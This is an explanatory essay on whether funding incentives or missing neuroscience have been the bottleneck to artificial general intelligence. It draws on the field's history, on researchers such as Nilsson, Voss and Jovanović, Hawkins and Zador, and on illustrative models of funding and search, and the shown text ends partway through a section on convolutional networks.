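# Funding incentives or missing neuroscience: what holds back artificial general intelligence?

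## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Researchers have been trying since the 1950s to build a machine with the general intelligence of a person, and they disagree about why it has taken so long. Some blame funding. They argue that money and careers go to work on systems that can soon do one profitable thing, so few people work on the general problem. Others hold that nobody can build general intelligence until neuroscientists find out how brains store memories, learn and compute. Some researchers reject both explanations.

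Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can learn and carry out most intellectual tasks people can. Narrow AI means a system built for one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess or diagnosing a disease. A system's breadth is separate from its skill. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser contrasts a pocket calculator, which beats every human at arithmetic but can do nothing else, with the first large language models, which wrote clumsily about almost anything.

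### From artificial intelligence to AGI

The field began with the broad aim. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed that ten men spend two months studying the subject at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. They conjectured that every feature of intelligence, including learning, could in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves, and they thought one summer might bring a significant advance on at least one of these.

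It took far longer, and many of the programs that followed were narrower than their makers had hoped. The General Problem Solver, an early attempt at an all-purpose reasoner, split a goal into subgoals until each was small enough for a simple rule. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, point out that it solved puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi but never learned anything. Cyc, which began in the mid-1980s, tried to reach real AI by writing down all of human common sense in formal logic. This was an enormous job in itself, and by their account the project soon abandoned the general aim and produced a useful database with a specialised reasoning program attached. Most of the field had by then settled on narrow AI, which Pennachin and Goertzel attribute to the difficulty of the original problem. Voss and Jovanović (2023), in *Why We Don't Have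 AGI Yet*, describe the same shift to narrow AI and also blame incentives.

The name AGI came from a search for a book title. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on AI of human breadth and beyond. Its working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he asked friends for something better, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel learned some years later that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used the phrase in 1997.

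The term still has no fixed meaning. According to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, Legg and two colleagues now run the institute, a platform for essays on AGI, and their launch essay defines AGI by all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) chose the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as their standard. To score AI systems against it, they took ten broad abilities from the psychology of human intelligence, gave them equal weight and adapted tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. Both definitions measure AI against people, and *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human thinking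 is not general in any meaningful way. Pennachin and Goertzel had already granted much of this, noting that most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but far better when the same problem is presented as a familiar social situation. "Roughly human breadth" is therefore a practical target, and it leaves open whether any mind could be good at everything.

### Neurons, networks and language models

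A neuron is a cell that carries electrical signals. It combines the signals it receives and, when their sum is large enough, sends out a pulse. A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes its signal to another, usually by releasing a chemical. Some synapses pass the signal more strongly than others.

An artificial neural network is a simplified version of this scheme. It consists of many small units of calculation, usually arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the units before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the sum. Each weight corresponds to the strength of a synapse in the brain. Training sets the weights. A program feeds the network an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process many times. The idea of neural networks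 is as old as the field, since the Dartmouth proposal lists "neuron nets" among its topics and says that they need more theoretical work.

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text, then trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. The numbers that training adjusts are called parameters, and nearly all of them are weights. Developers normally stop changing the weights once they release a model, so conversations with users don't change the network. Scaling means improving a model by training it with more computing power, data and parameters.

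The best of these models are now so capable that people disagree about whether AGI has already arrived. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, had declared in September that AGI was here, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. He gave no definition or test, and according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) no generally accepted test exists. Legg called such declarations premature. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, objected in November that AI still could not drive a car under all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours.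 If Huang is right, the question becomes what held AGI back in the past.

### What a bottleneck is

A bottleneck is the input whose increase would speed progress most if the other inputs stayed the same. In these terms, the 1955 Dartmouth proposal placed the bottleneck in knowledge rather than equipment. It allowed that the computers of the time might be too slow and too small to simulate the higher functions of the brain, but said the greater obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of them.

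People who ask about "the" bottleneck assume that there is one, but whether there is depends on how a field's inputs combine. The example below uses invented figures for a field with two inputs, funding at 100 and knowledge at 25, and compares what happens when either one doubles.

| Illustration: how progress depends on the inputs | At the start | Funding doubled | Knowledge doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
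| Progress equals the smaller input | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Progress equals the square root of their product | 50 | about 71 | about 71 |
| Progress equals their plain average | 62.5 | 112.5 | 75 |

Under the first rule, knowledge is the bottleneck in the full sense, because extra money adds no progress while doubling knowledge doubles it. Under the second rule, there is no main bottleneck, because doubling either input has the same effect, even though knowledge is four times scarcer at the start. Under the plain average, the inputs can substitute for each other, and the field gains most by doubling money, the more plentiful input.

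All three rules belong to one family of averages, which raise each input to a power *p*, average the results and take the *p*-th root. This gives the plain average when *p* is 1, the square-root rule when *p* is close to 0, and the smaller input when *p* is far below 0. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) applies the same family to a different problem, combining an AI system's scores on separate abilities. There, the choice of *p* determines how far a high score in one ability can offset a low score in another.

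Which factor looks like the bottleneck also depends on the size of the increases being compared. Under the square-root rule, adding 25 points of knowledge raises progress from 50 to about 71, while adding 25 points of funding raises it only to about 56, so knowledge looks like the bottleneck. But this comparison is arbitrary because dollars and scientific understanding share no unit, so nobody can say how many points of one equal 25 points of the other. Comparing percentage increases is hardly less arbitrary.

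Much of the dispute over AGI is about which rule applies. People who think no budget will help until we understand how the brain works are applying the smaller-input rule. Those who expect scaling to be enough believe that computing power, which money buys, can substitute for that understanding.

### Surface area and the bomb that money could not have bought

Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, use a research problem's "surface area" to think about when money helps, an idea they credit to Abram Demski. Surface area is how far a problem can be divided into defined parts that many well-funded researchers can work on at once. A bigger budget helps solve a problem with a large surface area sooner, because the parts are known and teams can work on them in parallel. Hiring a thousand more scientists does little when the surface area is small, because the problem may need a chain of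 theoretical breakthroughs, each depending on the one before.

Levin and Maas use the atomic bomb as their example. At its peak the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the bomb, took about 0.4% of the country's gross domestic product. They judge that if the government had spent ten or a hundred times that share on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still have had no working bomb by 1935. The basic science was too immature. Nobody had yet divided the task into parts, such as enriching uranium or shaping the explosive lenses that compress the core, so nobody could have known where to send the money. By 1942 physicists had identified those parts, and a huge engineering effort could work on them.

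Levin and Maas then describe three situations that AGI research might be in. In the first, which they thought most likely in 2020, basic research is still missing, and a crash programme would fail until somebody discovered the remaining elements of human-level thinking. In the second, the theory is already complete, perhaps without anyone having noticed, and only resources are missing, so developers could reach AGI by adding computing power, data and parameters to a system like GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. In the third, the field lacks one sudden insight that would be easy to apply and would turn existing technology into AGI almost overnight.

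These situations correspond to the possible answers to the question. If basic research is missing, knowledge is the bottleneck, and the neuroscience side is right provided that the missing research concerns the brain. If only resources are missing, money is the bottleneck until it becomes plentiful. After that, the remaining work is building and testing, and neither incentives nor brain science is the main limit. If one insight is missing, no amount of funding can determine when it will come. Levin and Maas name mathematics, theoretical computer science and cognitive neuroscience as fields it might come from.

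In 2020 they doubted that resources were all that was missing, partly because of what laboratories and companies were doing. No AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year, although five technology companies each had research budgets above $10 billion and could have paid for a convincing plan. They estimated that an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost roughly $80 billion a year, more than they thought private firms could afford. That last judgement no longer holds, since Google's parent company Alphabet alone expects to spend around $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related work in 2026, according to Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*.

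By Levin and Maas's reasoning, spending like this suggests that companies have found ways to use the money, and so that the surface area has grown. It is weaker evidence that the remaining steps lead to AGI, because much of the money pays for computers that serve ordinary customers. Funders have also misjudged the timing before, as the American defence research agency did with its Strategic Computing programme in the 1980s. Levin and Maas also list signs that depend less on anyone's confidence: a set of sub-problems that would together produce AGI if solved, a measured relation between resources and performance, several approaches that teams can try in parallel for each obstacle, and experiments that give quick results.

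### Three claims about money and knowledge

The complaint about funding incentives is better understood as an explanation of how basic research could stay missing than as a separate situation in this scheme. On this explanation, the discoveries are within reach, but nobody pays for the search. This is different from complaining about a shortage of money, and arguments about AGI often conflate the two complaints with a third claim, that knowledge is missing.

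If a shortage of money is holding back artificial general intelligence, a larger total should speed up progress even if funders divide it as they did before. Large budgets are now so common that it is hard to argue the whole field is short of money, though it may have been in earlier decades, and particular lines of research may still be.

If money goes to the wrong work, increasing the total may change little, because the extra would go to the same work. Dividing the same sum differently would help. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) calls the general pattern the "goal lottery", in which incentives, circumstances or luck lead researchers to adopt goals with too little merit. It counts AGI among these doubtful goals, so a person can believe that money is distorting AI research without wanting more of it spent on AGI. Voss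 and Jovanović, who do want more spent on AGI, complain in a single paper that AGI work is underfunded and that the incentives around it are misdirected.

The strongest of these claims, and the one that resembles physics in 1932, is that the knowledge is missing regardless of funding. On this view, neither a larger budget nor a better-directed one would produce AGI soon, because nobody could yet say which work to pay for. A milder version is that the knowledge is missing now but well-funded research would find it. That version is compatible with the complaint about misdirected money, and someone who holds both could reasonably ask funders to move money from AI products to brain research. To defend the strong version, the neuroscience side also has to show that the missing knowledge is about brains, when it might as easily be about mathematics or engineering, and that paying more people to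 look for it would not produce it much sooner.

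## The case that funding incentives are the bottleneck

The computer scientist Nils Nilsson spent twenty-three years at the research institute SRI International, where he directed work on Shakey, an early robot that could plan its own actions. When he proposed more work on general-purpose robots in the 1970s and 1980s, potential sponsors sometimes asked exactly what his robot would do. Nilsson (2010) recalls in his history of artificial intelligence that the answer "general purpose" seldom satisfied sponsors who had specific problems to solve.

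People who blame funding incentives for the slow arrival of AGI think that sponsors, employers and colleagues across the field rewarded work on specific problems. In their view, most researchers therefore did that work, and only a few people, with little money, worked on the general problem.

### Why researchers left the general problem

Nilsson (1995), in *Eye on the Prize*, described the field's shift from general problem-solving programs to "performance programs", which were highly competent but only in one area. He had helped develop one, PROSPECTOR, which advised geologists on where to look for minerals.

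In a passage that Ciro Santilli reproduces on his website, Nilsson also blames the shift on a wish for respectability. He kept hearing colleagues say that AI, once criticised for its "flossiness", had now made solid progress and should not risk its good name. He thought this caution had drawn effort away from "strong AI", the attempt to mechanise human-level intelligence, and towards "weak AI", which provides aids to human thought. Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, who had both signed the Dartmouth proposal, expressed similar views. Where colleagues review one another's grant applications, guarding a reputation has much the same effect as chasing money.

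Nilsson, in *Routes to the Summit*, puts more weight on the success of AI methods, which drew researchers away from human-level AI. He compares that goal to an unclimbed mountain. Researchers improved their methods for reaching it, including reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. These methods proved so useful that many researchers left the mountain for "green valleys", which were problems in biology, business and defence. This shift did not require sponsors to reject any proposals.

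Some researchers had given up on human-level AI earlier, at about the time that critics were pointing to serious obstacles. Early programs had succeeded only in limited settings, and the number of possibilities a program had to search grew explosively as problems got larger. Nilsson's account therefore allows that difficulty, as well as reward, may have been a cause. In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, a set of lecture slides, Nilsson (2008) listed genomics, geology, aeronautics and other fields that were using AI's tools, then observed that little work was going towards human-level AI and asked why.

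### How a general project turns into a narrow one

Voss and Jovanović give the most detailed answer. They say that tens of thousands of people do AI research but only a tiny number work directly on AGI. They count work only if it is an identified step in a detailed overall plan for reaching AGI, which excludes research on generative AI, including language models. This test is so demanding that someone who made an essential discovery while working on something else would fail it.

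They trace the neglect to what each group needs to keep going. Academics need publications, and companies need an impressive demonstration, or a program that beats people at some game, to raise their next round of funding. Almost everyone needs good scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing systems, and it is safer to beat an existing benchmark than to argue for a different one. A person who spends five years on a problem that nobody knows how to approach may end up with none of these.

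Benchmarks are a further problem because an early general system would do badly on them. Suppose one team has built a program that reads chest X-rays, and another a program that can learn almost anything, but slowly and clumsily, as a small child does. The first program would easily win on a test of reading X-rays. The second would also fail IQ tests and professional exams, which Voss and Jovanović regard as equally unsuitable for early general systems. A funder who relied on the scores would drop the project that was closer to AGI.

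Even a team with a good theory, enough money and suitable tests can fall into what Voss and Jovanović call the "Narrow AI Trap". People want to show as much progress as possible in the shortest time, and the quickest way is often for a programmer to solve the problem and write the solution into the program. For example, a team might have six months to show investors that its general learner can book a flight. The system could learn by trial and error how airlines, dates and connections work, but it might not be ready in time. If a programmer wrote rules for these instead, the demonstration would work, but the system would be no better at learning anything else, because the demonstration would rely on the programmer's intelligence. Voss and Jovanović call this "external" intelligence, in contrast to the "internal" intelligence of a system that can adapt by itself.

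They also blame the training of leading AI experts, most of whom now come from statistics, mathematics or formal logic. This background, they argue, makes it almost impossible to see what AGI requires from a cognitive perspective. They add that rich people who say they want to help humanity often fund the latest fad.

Nilsson had already proposed tests that would make the trap harder to fall into. In 1996 he challenged researchers to build a robot that could run errands in an ordinary office building. It would have to do, or learn from instruction to do, any task that people there might reasonably expect of a machine with its sensors and arms, and it would have to work for a year without returning to the factory for reprogramming. Its builders could not program all the solutions in advance because they could not foresee every request. In 2005 he suggested measuring progress towards human-level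 AI by the fraction of paid human jobs that machines could do acceptably. Better benchmarks are therefore possible, but someone would still have to fund a system during the years it failed them.

### What a funder's patience decides

Suppose a narrow project has a 60% chance of paying 1 unit in two years, while a general project has a 5% chance of paying 100 units in ten years. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives 0.6 for the narrow project and 5 for the general one, so a funder who didn't mind waiting would choose the general project.

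Most funders mind waiting, which economists represent with a yearly discount. At 10%, each year of waiting divides a payment's present value by 1.1, so a payment of 1 is worth about 0.91 today if it arrives in one year and about 0.83 if it arrives in two. The last column of the table shows the results if the general project's chance of success is only 1%.

| Illustration: value today | Narrow project (60% chance) | General project (5% chance) | General project (1% chance) |
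|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | 0.60 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% a year | 0.50 | 1.93 | 0.39 |
| 35% a year | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

With a 5% chance of success, the choice depends on how heavily the funder discounts future returns. At a 10% discount rate, the general project is worth almost four times as much as the narrow one. The two are worth the same at about 30%, and at 35% the general project is worth less. This supports the incentive argument, because a funder can judge the science correctly and still choose the narrow project.

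The last column is a problem for the argument that funding incentives are the bottleneck. At a 1% chance of success, even the funder with a 10% discount prefers the narrow project, and one reason for such low odds might be that nobody knows how to build a general system. When funders choose narrow work, an outsider cannot tell from that choice alone whether they are impatient or think, perhaps correctly, that the general project would fail.

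Some investors say openly that they are impatient. Futurism's *If We Ever Want Artificial General Intelligence, Governments Need To Invest In It* reports on a panel of technology investors at a conference in Prague, who agreed that venture capitalists want their money back, with a profit, within five to ten years. Tak Lo, a partner at a firm that backs young technology companies, said that he liked general AI as an intellectual but less as an investor. Marian Gazdik, another panellist, said that investors fund something only when they can see the end of the tunnel, and compared them to sheep that wait for somebody else to make the first big move. A fixed time limit is harsher than a discount, because an investor who had to be out by year ten would value the general project in the example at nothing if it paid off in year twelve, however large the payoff.

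The panel concluded that governments would have to pay. A government has no shareholders waiting for a return, and once public money had produced a few promising solutions, private investors could take up the best of them. Another argument for public funding is that a private investor may capture only part of the benefit of AGI. In the example, if competitors and customers captured four-fifths of it, the investor would count the payoff as 20 instead of 100. At a 10% discount rate, the general project would then be worth 0.39 to the investor, less than the narrow one, but still 1.93 to a government that counted the benefit to everybody.

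None of the panellists could say concretely how a government should invest in AGI. Some suggested giving the money to private managers such as themselves, a suggestion Futurism advises readers to treat with scepticism. Their forecast about private money also looks wrong now that technology companies spend so much on AI.

Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, distrusts companies for a different reason. According to *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020), he worries that AGI research at large corporations would concentrate the world's wealth and bias government policy in their favour. He argues for open-source development, in which anybody can read and reuse the code. He shares the view that most AI research aims at the wrong thing. Nilsson quotes a website of the AGI research institute that Goertzel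 chaired, which contrasts AGI with the very specialised systems of mainstream AI. But his objection to corporate AGI would apply even if corporations funded it generously.

### How many projects were aiming at AGI

If the incentive argument is right, there should have been few serious attempts at AGI before the recent boom. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, twice tried to list every active project. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) lists 45. Three years later, Fitzgerald and colleagues found 72, in 37 countries.

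Most of that increase came from better searching. Both surveys relied on published information such as research papers, project websites and news articles. For the second, the researchers also searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and followed up suggestions from readers of the first. When they applied the wider search to 2017, they found 70 projects active that year, 57 of which were still active in 2020. The number of projects had therefore barely changed in three years. Both totals are minimums, because the researchers searched mainly in English and could not count secret projects.

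They counted a project as active if it had published any update in the previous three years, even one that showed no progress. Most of the 72 projects were small or medium-sized, with "small" meaning about five full-time staff or fewer. The four largest were the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI and two academic projects in Lausanne, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. The largest projects had more than 100 times as many staff as the smallest. The researchers separately listed projects that said they were working on AGI but showed little other sign of it.

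These figures support the claim that few people were working directly on AGI, but they are weaker evidence of why. About half of the projects belonged to private companies, and many hoped to sell AGI as a product, so some private backers were willing to pay for work on AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues themselves attribute the field's focus on narrow AI to the technical difficulty of AGI. One would expect a short list of small projects whether the money was going elsewhere or nobody had a convincing plan.

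The surveys also excluded projects that did only deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) and related work, unless they explicitly aimed at AGI. The researchers found far too many such projects to examine one by one, and they noted that experts disagreed about whether deep learning could lead to AGI. But today's large language models are a product of deep learning, so the count omits many of the people who were improving the methods behind the most general systems that now exist. If those methods lead towards AGI, far more than 72 projects were working on it, most of them without saying so.

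### Whether there was a general approach worth funding

Funding can only have been the bottleneck if more money would have made some neglected approach work or paid for a search that found a working one. Voss and Jovanović's short answer to why AGI has not arrived is that no project has had both the right theory and adequate funding, which makes funding only half of what was missing.

Voss and Jovanović favour cognitive architectures, designs that set out all the essential parts of a mind and how they work together. Researchers have built such systems for decades, but Voss and Jovanović acknowledge that none has shown enough commercial promise to win wide adoption or much money. They partly blame the designs, which they consider too modular, inefficient and lacking a deep theory of learning. More generous funding for these projects would therefore have gone to designs that they themselves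 think were flawed. They say a newer architecture of their own overcomes these faults.

They have a stake in the argument. Voss works at AIGO.ai, and Fitzgerald and colleagues list him as the leader of one AGI project and Goertzel as the leader of two. GoodAI, which organised the Prague conference, is on the same list. Their confidence in the approach is therefore weak evidence that it would have worked, though their stake doesn't make the argument wrong, since people who believe an approach is being neglected are the most likely to start working on it.

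Proponents explain the lack of results by saying that existing benchmarks cannot detect an early AGI. That may well be true, but a system that will never become an AGI also scores badly, so funders cannot use low scores to tell the two apart. Minsky argued in 1961 that a learning system needs a graded sequence of problems, each of which it can solve by combining methods it developed for the one before. Such a sequence would be a fairer test, because a general system could make steady progress along it, with no new programming between the steps, while failing every standard benchmark. Proponents who could show this progress would have a much stronger claim on public money than those who ask funders to trust a theory.

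Language models are a harder problem for the argument. In 2023 Voss and Jovanović thought it extremely unlikely that these models would grow into AGI with minor enhancements, partly because they "fundamentally lack robust reasoning". That objection no longer holds, now that a mathematician working with the model Claude has proved the Riemann hypothesis. Their objection that the models learn almost nothing after training has held up better. Still, companies competing for customers and investors built the broadest AI systems in existence, whereas the incentive argument implies that they would build only narrow ones.

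Despite his trouble with sponsors, Nilsson had seen why this might happen. He predicted that the prospect of replacing expensive workers with machines would create an irresistible urge to automate whatever people do for pay. A machine that can do many jobs has a larger market than a machine that does one, so commercial pressure began to favour such machines once companies could sell them. The complaint about incentives changed as a result, and some critics, such as the AI researcher François Chollet, now say that language models are crowding out other routes to general intelligence.

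DeepMind and OpenAI raise a similar difficulty. Both said they were aiming for AGI and had money to pursue it, and both relied mainly on neural networks instead of cognitive architectures. Voss and Jovanović describe DeepMind as only "nominally" working on AGI, and they would presumably say that it had fallen into the trap. But its researchers may have judged the alternatives less likely to work. In that case cognitive architectures would have stayed short of money even if every funder had been patient.

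## The case that missing neuroscience is the bottleneck

People who blame missing neuroscience say that early designs for a general system persuaded so few funders because the designers were guessing at how a mind works. On this view, designers will keep guessing until neuroscientists can explain the human mind, the only kind that everyone agrees is general.

In a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Jeff Hawkins said he firmly believed that nobody would create fully intelligent machines until people understood how the human brain works. Hawkins founded a centre for theoretical neuroscience in 2002 and the company Numenta in 2005, and his team tries to reverse-engineer the neocortex, the sheet of tissue that makes up most of the human brain.

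### Whether AGI needs brain science or would only gain from it

A moment later Hawkins made a weaker claim, that studying the brain is the fastest way to machine intelligence. If brain science is necessary, as he first claimed, every other route will fail however much money goes into it. A single AGI built without brain science would disprove that stronger claim but not the weaker one, because studying the brain might still have been faster.

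The best-known case that brain research can help AI is *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022), a white paper by 27 researchers, among them Hawkins, Yann LeCun and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. It argues that investment in NeuroAI, the field where neuroscience and AI meet, would speed up progress. It holds that AI quite likely needs new inspiration from natural intelligence, but does not claim that AGI is impossible without it. In *AI researchers announce NeuroAI agenda*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, some readers doubted that the list of names meant much, and participants weighed the signatories' seniority against the objection that 27 people can hold a view even as it loses support.

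Brain research could help without being the bottleneck, since faster chips and better data would also help, perhaps more. Hawkins's claim that brain research is the "fastest way" comes closer to calling it the bottleneck, because it ranks brain research above the alternatives.

His confidence rests on a theory about the neocortex, which by his account fills 70 to 75% of the human brain and looks remarkably similar throughout. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle argued that all of it works on the same principle. On this view, one patch handles sight and another hearing only because one receives signals from the eyes and the other from the ears. Hawkins points to people born blind, in whom the region that would normally handle sight takes up other work. If he and Mountcastle are right, the missing knowledge is decisive but fairly compact, because neuroscientists could account for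 touch, language and mathematics by explaining one complicated circuit instead of hundreds of specialised ones.

Hawkins also thought in 2019 that most of the necessary neuroscience was already understood. He said that Numenta had made a breakthrough about three years earlier and that the remaining work would take time and effort but involved no big mystery. He admitted that most people would disagree. If he was right, machines built on his principles might have been expected to lead by now, but the systems with the broadest abilities came from scaling language models. His premature optimism does not refute the general claim that missing neuroscience is the bottleneck, but it does show how hard it is to tell when anyone understands the brain well enough.

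### The embodied Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges text with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Zador and colleagues object that this leaves out everything an animal does with its body. Their "embodied Turing test" compares behaviour instead of conversation, and compares machines with animals as well as people. To pass, an artificial beaver would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel would have to jump through trees, so that nobody could distinguish its behaviour from the real animal's. The artificial animal could be a robot or a simulated body in a simulated world.

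Zador and colleagues propose a series of such tests, progressing from worms and flies through fish and rodents to primates. For each species, researchers would film natural behaviour in three dimensions and build a virtual body with realistic bones, muscles and tendons. They would then design a controller for that body, guided by recordings of the animal's neurons and maps of their connections. Separate tests could cover movement, memory, social behaviour and continual learning (learning new things during use without forgetting old ones). In Levin and Maas's terms, the plan would enlarge the problem's surface area, because many teams could work on different species and skills at once.

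The argument for starting with animals comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who called abstract thought a new trick, perhaps less than 100,000 years old, that works only because much older sensing and movement skills support it. Zador and colleagues infer that most of the work of building general AI lies in matching animals' abilities, and that the step from there to human intelligence would be considerably smaller. They add that animals cope with unfamiliar situations far better than AI does and use far less energy. By their figures, a human brain uses about 20 watts, while training GPT-3 took over 1,000 megawatt-hours. That much electricity would run a brain for about 5,700 years, although the comparison leaves out any energy that went into the brain's evolution.

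AI has not progressed in the order this argument suggests. As NDTV reported in November 2026, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, while AI, by LeCun's account, still could not drive a car under all conditions. Evidently a system can do research mathematics without first acquiring an animal's physical skills. This counts against Moravec's claim that abstract thought works only on top of such skills, but not against the view that the physical skills are harder to build. How much that difficulty matters for AGI depends on the definition. If AGI has to carry out most *intellectual* tasks, an artificial squirrel is not obviously a step toward it.

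### The only agreed example, and the size of the search

*Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis and colleagues, 2017) gives the classic argument for looking at the brain. It starts from the premise that the space of possible designs for a human-level AI is vast and very few of them work, and adds that the human brain is "the only existing proof" that such an intelligence is possible. Demis Hassabis is a co-founder of DeepMind, so this was also the view of someone running a large AI laboratory.

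A working example proves that a goal is reachable, but not that anyone must understand the example to build another. Evolution produced brains without understanding anything, by varying animals' bodies and behaviour and keeping what survived. Training a neural network is also a search, and the people who run it need not understand what it finds. This is a serious objection to the claim that brain science is necessary, but a much weaker objection to the claim that it would save time, because evolution took hundreds of millions of years. Zador and colleagues say that studying the brain's circuits would let engineers use the results of the search that evolution has already done.

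A made-up example illustrates how much time this could save. Suppose a design for AGI comes down to twenty yes-or-no choices, such as whether the network has loops or whether it stores single events separately from general knowledge. There are 2²⁰ possible designs, or about a million, so a laboratory that tested 100 a year would need more than 10,000 years to test them all. If neuroscientists could say how the brain settles ten of the choices, 2¹⁰ designs would remain, or 1,024, and the same laboratory would finish in just over ten years. At least one of the remaining designs would be certain to work, because the brain's own design would be among them.

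The saving depends partly on the example's assumption that each design either succeeds completely or fails completely, so that a near miss teaches the laboratory nothing. If the laboratory could settle each choice separately, by checking which option made the system somewhat better, about twenty comparisons would be enough and knowledge of the brain would save little. Scaling seems to work roughly like this, since developers can measure small improvements. The value of neuroscience therefore depends largely on whether developers can reach AGI through such improvements or would see no progress until the whole design was right.

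The example also assumes that neuroscientists know which ten facts about the brain belong on the list. The brain has countless features, many of which may exist only because it is made of living cells. Hawkins agrees that a machine need not copy all of them, and says researchers can work out which principles are necessary once they know how the brain works. Zador and colleagues call separating the necessary features from the rest the greatest challenge they face.

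Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, doubts that anyone can find the principles of intelligence by looking at brains alone. Researchers need some idea of what to look for before they can draw principles from measurements of neurons. The most useful ideas in neurobiology often came from other fields. Information theory, which Claude Shannon developed to study communication, suggested how neurons might encode signals efficiently, and statistical physics supplied models of memory. If Gershman is right, the missing knowledge may be a theory of computation that would help both engineers and neuroscientists, and more brain data would not necessarily supply it. Hawkins might partly agree. He told Fridman that neuroscience had an enormous amount of mostly correct data and very little theory to organize it, but he expects the theory to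 come from people who study the neocortex.

### What AI took from the neuron

The remaining argument is historical. If most of AI's great advances began in neuroscience, it is reasonable to expect the next one to begin there too. Zador and colleagues open by saying that neuroscience "has long been an essential driver of progress" in AI. Gershman looked at the same history and concluded that AI researchers took loose inspiration from the brain, but that ideas flowed mostly from AI to neuroscience.

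The published record also probably overstates neuroscience's contribution to AI. Bavaresco (2026), in *Are Recent Generative AI Models ‘Thinking’ Thanks to ‘Brain-Inspired’ Design Choices?*, points out that researchers publish the brain-inspired ideas that succeeded, and that even then it is hard to tell whether the brain idea caused the success. The label "brain-inspired" is vague. It can refer to a computation in the hippocampus (a region involved in memory), a computation in the part of the cortex that first processes what the eyes see, or just a metaphor.

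The artificial neuron is the oldest idea that AI borrowed from neuroscience. In 1943 Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a logician, described a unit that fires only when enough of its inputs are firing. A unit with two inputs acts as a logical "and" if it needs both to fire, and as a logical "or" if one is enough. If some inputs can also block firing, such units can be combined to compute any expression in elementary logic. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt used similar units in a network that learned to recognise patterns by adjusting its connections.

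McCulloch and Pitts took very little from biology: neurons either fire or do not, they add up their inputs, and some inputs excite while others inhibit. They left out the variety of neurons, the chemistry and almost all the wiring. The historian of science Matthew Cobb says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all".

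Engineers could have found the parts of a neural network without studying the brain. Shannon had shown in the 1930s that electrical switches can carry out logic, and statisticians already used weighted sums to sort cases into groups. But engineers might not have thought of connecting thousands of such units and storing all of the machine's knowledge in the connections. People who started from logic tended to build systems like Cyc, with its hand-written facts. Of the ideas borrowed from the brain, storing knowledge in connections is the best evidence for the neuroscience side, though what researchers borrowed was already common knowledge in the 1940s.

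### Visual cortex and convolutional networks

In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported recordings from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Some of the cells, which they called simple cells, responded to light only in one small part of the cat's view. Light in the centre of that area might excite a cell, while light beside the centre inhibited it. In 1980 the computer scientist Kunihiko Fukushima used these and later findings to design the neocognitron, a layered network for recognising shapes. LeCun and colleagues trained a network of this type to read handwritten digits in 1989. Its descendants, convolutional networks, came to dominate computer vision once computers were fast enough and image collections were large enough.

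A convolutional network checks for the same small pattern, such as a vertical edge, at every position in an image. Suppose an image is 100 by 100 pixels, and a detector at each of the 10,000 positions covers a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. If every detector had its own 25 weights, training would have to set 250,000 numbers. In a convolutional network, all the detectors share the same 25 weights, which makes learning far easier. Once the network learns to detect an edge in one corner, it can also detect that edge everywhere else in the image.

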